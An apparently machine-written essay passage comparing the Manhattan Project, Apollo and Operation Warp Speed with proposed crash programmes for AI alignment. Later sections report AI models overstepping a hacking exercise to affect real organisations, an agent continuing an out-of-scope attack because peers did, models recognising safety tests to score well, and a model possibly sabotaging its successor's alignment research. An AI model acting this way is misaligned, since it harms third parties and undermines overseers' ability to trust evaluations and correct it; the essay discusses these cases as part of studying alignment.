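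The history of solar power suggests that they were right. In 2012 MIT Technology Review wrote that no renewable technology could compete with fossil fuels on price. Solar panels are now among the cheapest sources of electricity in much of the world. Research mattered, but so did generous subsidies for buyers, especially in Germany, and years of practice in Chinese factories. No single agency ran the effort, and it had no end date.

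### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, with a goal of 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, the first by January 2021. It started with almost $10 billion and spent more later. The regulator authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the announcement, and a second a week later.

The first condition was largely met, though nobody had ever brought a vaccine against a human coronavirus to market. Vaccines had a two-century record, and researchers had worked for years on related viruses and on the messenger RNA technique that the first two vaccines used. It was close to an ideal case for Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. The officials in charge also dealt with uncertainty as the Manhattan Project had. They backed six vaccines based on three technologies and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, accepting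 that they might have to throw doses away. Some of the six fell behind or never reached American patients, but this had little effect on the overall result.

The pandemic supplied the crisis, and leaders in both parties were willing to pay. As with the bomb, there was no long debate beforehand. The government was again the main customer, so the manufacturers knew they had a buyer.

The programme's share of the credit is harder to judge. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech took no American money to develop the first vaccine, although they had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. Other countries funded vaccines too. But Americans would probably not have had so many doses so soon if companies had waited for trial results before building manufacturing capacity.

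The programme did less well once its success depended on people's behaviour. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth* notes that political support split once the vaccines arrived. Millions of adults refused them. The programme's mixed results support Logsdon's distinction between things and behaviour.

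### Calls for another Manhattan Project

Wellerstein set up an automatic news search for the phrase "new Manhattan Project" and found that someone called for one almost every week. His *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) lists proposals for projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, and one to protect the island of Manhattan from the sea. Such calls were rare during the Cold War and became common after it ended.

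Wellerstein objects that people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually mean a large government investment and forget the project's other features. The original was secret, so nobody could have called for it in public. It escaped normal oversight, and its purpose drifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. He would accept another only against a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. This is a good argument against copying the whole project, but a weaker one against copying a single part, such as the parallel routes. Foray and colleagues object more narrowly that Manhattan and Apollo are "not the right models" for today's challenges. They say government research aimed at a specific goal can still be very valuable if its design fits the problem.

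Supporters can reply that the comparison doesn't have to be an accurate plan. Shellenberger (2013), who wanted a large public investment in clean energy, argued that voters would accept higher energy prices only if the project inspired them. According to Reason's *A 10-Year Energy Plan?*, he and his co-author Ted Nordhaus cite both the bomb and the moon landing as precedents. The economist Jeffrey Sachs signed up to a Global Apollo Programme against climate change. It was founded, Sachs (2015) writes, on the idea that a deliberate effort backed by public money can steer the development of the technologies people need. The history of Apollo and the Manhattan Project supports that modest claim.

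The most ambitious version comes from another economist, Mariana Mazzucato, whose book *Mission Economy* (2021) applies the moonshot to public policy in general. The Institute on Governance's *Mission Driven Research and Innovation* (2022) credits her with turning the idea into a systematic approach. A Boston Review article questions whether it can work for a goal like reducing inequality, which would have passionate enemies, whereas Apollo excited the public. This overstates Apollo's popularity, since most Americans told pollsters in the 1960s that it wasn't worth the money. But Apollo's opponents mainly objected to the expense, while opponents of redistribution stand to lose something if it succeeds.

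The evidence that such names raise money is mixed. Nixon got his cancer law within a year of comparing the task to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. In January 2009 a House member introduced the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, a bill with seven technical goals, including nuclear fusion and carbon storage with no more than a 1% chance of a leak in 5,000 years. Apollo and the Manhattan Project had each had a single target. Supporters offered the bill as an amendment that June, and the House rejected it by 256 votes to 172.

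Congress later approved far more through the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The two laws gave the Department of Energy a one-time increase of $85 billion for innovation, more than five times its regular funding for such work over the same three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation* (2025).

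## Apollo and Manhattan Project comparisons for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. This includes systems more capable than the people in charge of them, who may be unable to check those systems' work.

Many comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project or Apollo are about building AI, not aligning it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) favours an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, with safety research as one part of it. Either programme could produce AGI without anyone learning how to control it, so a crash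 programme for alignment needs a separate justification.

### A crash programme for alignment

That argument usually starts from how little effort has gone into alignment. In 2023 advocates counted about 300 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, against perhaps 100,000 in machine learning. They argued that nobody could have expected so small a field to solve the problem, so its failure was little evidence that the problem was insoluble. They wanted billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as Operation Warp Speed or the moon landing. The argument removes one reason for pessimism without showing that a larger effort would be likely to succeed.

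*A+AI* (2024) proposes a crash project on the dangers of AI, including alignment, with thousands or even tens of thousands of researchers. The Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers. One objection is that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand ideas of what AI safety means. *A+AI* doesn't treat this as fatal, but concludes that the project should start relatively small. That advice is sensible, but it gives up much of the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which could hire tens of thousands of people because its managers knew what most of them should build.

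Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has already directed $336 million to alignment research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). That is less than 2% of what the Manhattan Project cost, though it excludes what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. Britain has also set up an Alignment Project with international backing. AlgorithmWatch objects that such funding prioritizes superintelligence over questions like democratic governance.

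*Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) sketches one of the more concrete versions of an alignment project, in which dozens of the best AI scientists would build and align AGI with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. They would need a rough roadmap, and van Merwijk thought nobody had one. Without it, he doubted that even 40 well-funded top scientists could solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. He wanted researchers to narrow down the possible approaches first, so that a large project would have something to scale up.

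A commenter replying to van Merwijk contrasted alignment with the atomic bomb project in 1942. The main things physicists didn't know about making a uranium bomb were how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast a plant could separate the isotope. Dividing the amount by the rate would tell them how long the job would take. Early estimates of the amount varied tenfold, which implied anything from one year to ten. The bomb might have come too late for the war, but physicists knew how to calculate the time it would take. Nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment, because nobody knows which quantities to use.

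In 2019, Martin and Halina made a similar point about AI in general in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The bomb's builders could draw on half a century of atomic physics, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence, so they thought a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment. The other differences they listed were the Manhattan Project's clear goal, its concentration of experts who had fled Europe, its money, and the fear of a Nazi bomb.

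Part of this has dated badly. Companies have since spent far more on AI than the Manhattan Project cost and have built very capable systems without a settled theory of intelligence, so a missing theory evidently doesn't always stop a well-funded effort. But those companies could measure whether each new model performed better than the last, and everyone at the Trinity test in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked. It is much less clear what the equivalent test for alignment would be.

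Martin and Halina did accept one similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project. Many of the scientists who built the bomb objected to its use on cities but had little say in the decision. People who learned how to align AI might likewise have little control over whose intentions the AI served.

### The Manhattan project framing

The most direct criticism of the comparison comes from the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they identify five assumptions that people often make when they talk about "solving" alignment:

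1. Alignment is binary, so a system is either aligned or it isn't.
2. It is a natural kind, a real category like gold, rather than one name for several different things.
3. It is mainly a technical and scientific problem.
4. People can realistically achieve it.
5. It is clearly operationalizable, which means that researchers can turn it into something they can test.

The atomic bomb fits this description well. Friederich and Dung argue that each assumption may not hold for alignment, and there is evidence against most of them.

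The behaviour of current models suggests that alignment is not "binary". In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model that does this in about a fifth of runs is not reliably aligned, but it differs from one that does it in every run.

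Alignment doesn't look much like a natural kind either. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that researchers differ on whether AI should follow instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. An AI that carried out every instruction would sometimes help its user do things the user would later regret or most other people would condemn.

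Leaving out the question of whom the AI should obey can keep the problem technical. A commenter on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* defends that narrower meaning of "solving alignment" but admits it is "arguably useless". Großmann adds that well-aligned systems can still do harm together, for example through competition, so aligning each one might not be enough.

Großmann collects mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify that every possible AI system will behave as intended in every situation. These results are less damaging to the prospect of achieving alignment than they sound, because they concern the worst case. Engineers regularly verify particular programs even though no method can verify every program.

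His evidence about testing is more worrying. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so a model may score well partly because it has recognised the test.

Friederich and Dung worry that the framing may push society towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. A company that sees alignment as a single problem that a determined effort will solve could keep building more powerful systems and count on the solution arriving in time. It could also treat an announcement that alignment is "solved" as a reason to stop worrying.

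The same framing can lead to the opposite policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, also treats alignment as something people will either solve or not. It concludes that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until they solve it. So people who believe alignment is solvable favour speed mainly when they expect a solution soon.

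The best reply to Friederich and Dung is that a crash programme can do without most of the five assumptions by aiming at particular failures instead of alignment as a whole. Großmann describes a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an AI agent noted that an attack was outside its intended task but went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is recognisably a failure even without a theory of human values, and research that made it rarer would be worth funding.

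A programme of this kind would be a way of paying for research, the role in which the war on cancer was more successful. Because nobody knows which approach will work, it should back several, as the Manhattan Project did. But its supporters would have to stop promising a solution by a certain date. Kennedy could make that promise about the moon because his advisers had good reason to think a landing was feasible, which was Logsdon's first condition. Anyone who makes it about alignment is guessing, and it would be dangerous for AI companies to plan around that guess.

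### Apollo as a measure of difficulty

Some AI researchers use Apollo to describe how hard alignment might be, without claiming that anyone will solve it. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale to show how widely opinions about alignment varied. It had five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP, and impossible. P vs NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.

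Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in November 2025 to explain why he was still worried. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned", and thought alignment would be no harder than the steam engine if the only remaining task were to train away bad behaviour that people could easily detect. But he thought the hard part hadn't arrived yet. People could still tell whether a model had misbehaved by reading through what it had done, but he expected this to become unreliable with systems that were much smarter than people or had learned to hide their aims. He thought the Apollo range was still very possible, and was somewhat sceptical that alignment was as hard as P vs NP.

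More optimistic researchers replied that each generation of models can help supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and might work. But a misaligned model that helps design its successor could sabotage the research and pass on its own aims.

The evidence from late 2026 hasn't ruled out the Apollo range. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently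 ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Anthropic also says its assessment is limited, partly because models' tendencies might change suddenly as they grow and because models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. If today's models are safe largely because they are weak, their record is a poor guide to whether people can align stronger ones.

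Others object that a mistake in alignment could be fatal even if the problem is only as hard as building a steam engine. In 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle and, according to one story, crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes. Later engineers could add brakes, but a comparable mistake with a superintelligent AI might leave nobody able to correct it.

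Defenders of the scale answer that a problem people must solve on the first attempt wouldn't count as "steam engine". Both sides have a point, because the scale combines the amount of work a problem needs and the number of attempts it allows into one measure. A problem could need little work but allow only one attempt.

Apollo had another chance after a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts in January 1967. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew a crew 21 months later. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, uses the programme as a standard of care and argues that AI companies fall far short of it. He estimates that research on making AI more capable receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. This is one of the better uses of the comparison because a dangerous project calls for care whether or not it is likely to succeed, so the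 argument doesn't depend on whether alignment is feasible.

### Counting person-years

In early 2026, an alignment researcher tried to quantify Olah's scale by estimating how many years of full-time work each problem had taken. The estimates are rough. The researcher got most of them by asking language models, and some of the models' ranges for alignment didn't overlap.

| Problem | Estimated person-years of work | Result |
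|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 | Reasonably safe engines |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | Six landings |
| P vs NP, since 1971 | 3,000 to 6,000 | Unsolved |
| AI alignment, since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 | Unsolved |

The researcher then asked what the older fields had achieved after a similar amount of work. Rocketry reached that amount between about 1945, when German V-2 rockets were hitting London, and 1954, four years before NASA existed. Steam engine safety reached it between about 1870 and 1900, when engineers had worked out much or nearly all of what they needed. To the researcher, alignment seemed further along than rocketry was at that stage but less far along than steam engine safety, perhaps 10% to 20% complete.

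If so, alignment would take between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years in total, which is at least as much as steam engine safety may have needed but far less than Apollo. This estimate depends mostly on the percentage of the work already done, which is a personal judgement. If the field were only 1% of the way there, the total would be between 360,000 and 2.7 million person-years, which is close to Apollo.

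P vs NP doesn't fit the pattern. The researcher guessed that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, about the same as steam engine safety, yet Olah placed it beyond Apollo. The researcher concluded that the scale measures effort only up to Apollo, and beyond that measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that governments can't reliably buy with money and staff. A crash programme is therefore much more likely to solve a problem like Apollo than one like P vs NP.

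P vs NP may not stay at the hard end of the scale for long. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that it was still open on 28 November 2026. But that week OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI proof of a closely related result that many computer scientists had considered well out of reach. Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist, wrote that he now felt a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". If such a proof arrives soon, "as hard as P vs NP" will no longer mean what Olah meant by it. Estimates in person-years will also become less useful as AI does more of the work.

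### Aiming for the moon without calculus

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, used the analogy of a trip to the moon to argue that alignment researchers weren't ready for a project that ambitious. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016), he credits the idea, usually called the rocket alignment analogy, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

Soares imagines a world that has invented aircraft but doesn't understand calculus or the motion of planets. With enough trial and error, its engineers might get a rocket into space. They still couldn't reach the moon by pointing the rocket at it, because gravity bends the rocket's path. In the analogy, getting into space stands for building powerful AI, choosing a landing site stands for deciding what the AI should do, and plotting a course stands for alignment.

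Soares argues that people in that world should begin with a simpler question: how fast, and at what angle, would they have to fire a cannonball to put it into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air? A practical engineer might object that nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons, but Soares replies that people who can't answer the cannonball question aren't ready to attempt the moon. His equivalent question for AI is whether anyone could program an immensely powerful computer to reliably pursue one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

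This argument avoids the usual weakness of the appeal to the moon, because Soares doesn't assume that alignment is feasible. He also draws attention to the existing theory behind the moon landing, which the saying leaves out. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687, so engineers could calculate a route to the moon long before they could build a rocket to follow it. This was partly why Kennedy's advisers could tell him that a landing was feasible. If alignment still lacks a comparable theory, nobody can honestly tell a president that it is feasible.

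The premise that alignment needs a theory of this kind is doubtful. Steam engines pumped water out of mines a century before anyone developed thermodynamics, the science that explains them. Their makers learned from boilers that burst, and the theory developed alongside the engineering. The companies that built today's AI models also worked largely by trial and error. If Hubinger is right that most of those models are fairly well aligned, people have made real progress on alignment without an equivalent of calculus.

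Soares also admits that before calculus existed, it would have been hard to tell useful research from a dead end. MIRI chose to study decision theory and how to reason about unproved mathematical claims. It has since turned to advocating a halt to AI development, which suggests it no longer expects the mathematics to be ready in time.

Even a complete theory of alignment might leave most of the work to do, just as theory alone wasn't enough to reach the moon. In 1930, Newton's laws were more than two centuries old, but rocket builders still lacked suitable fuels and heat-resistant materials.

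Alignment can develop as steam engines did only if people can notice failures and survive them. A burst boiler was impossible to miss, and it destroyed only one engine. People could also find and study the nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 overstepped, and try to correct the behavior. Trial and error would work much less well on a model that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected it was being tested.
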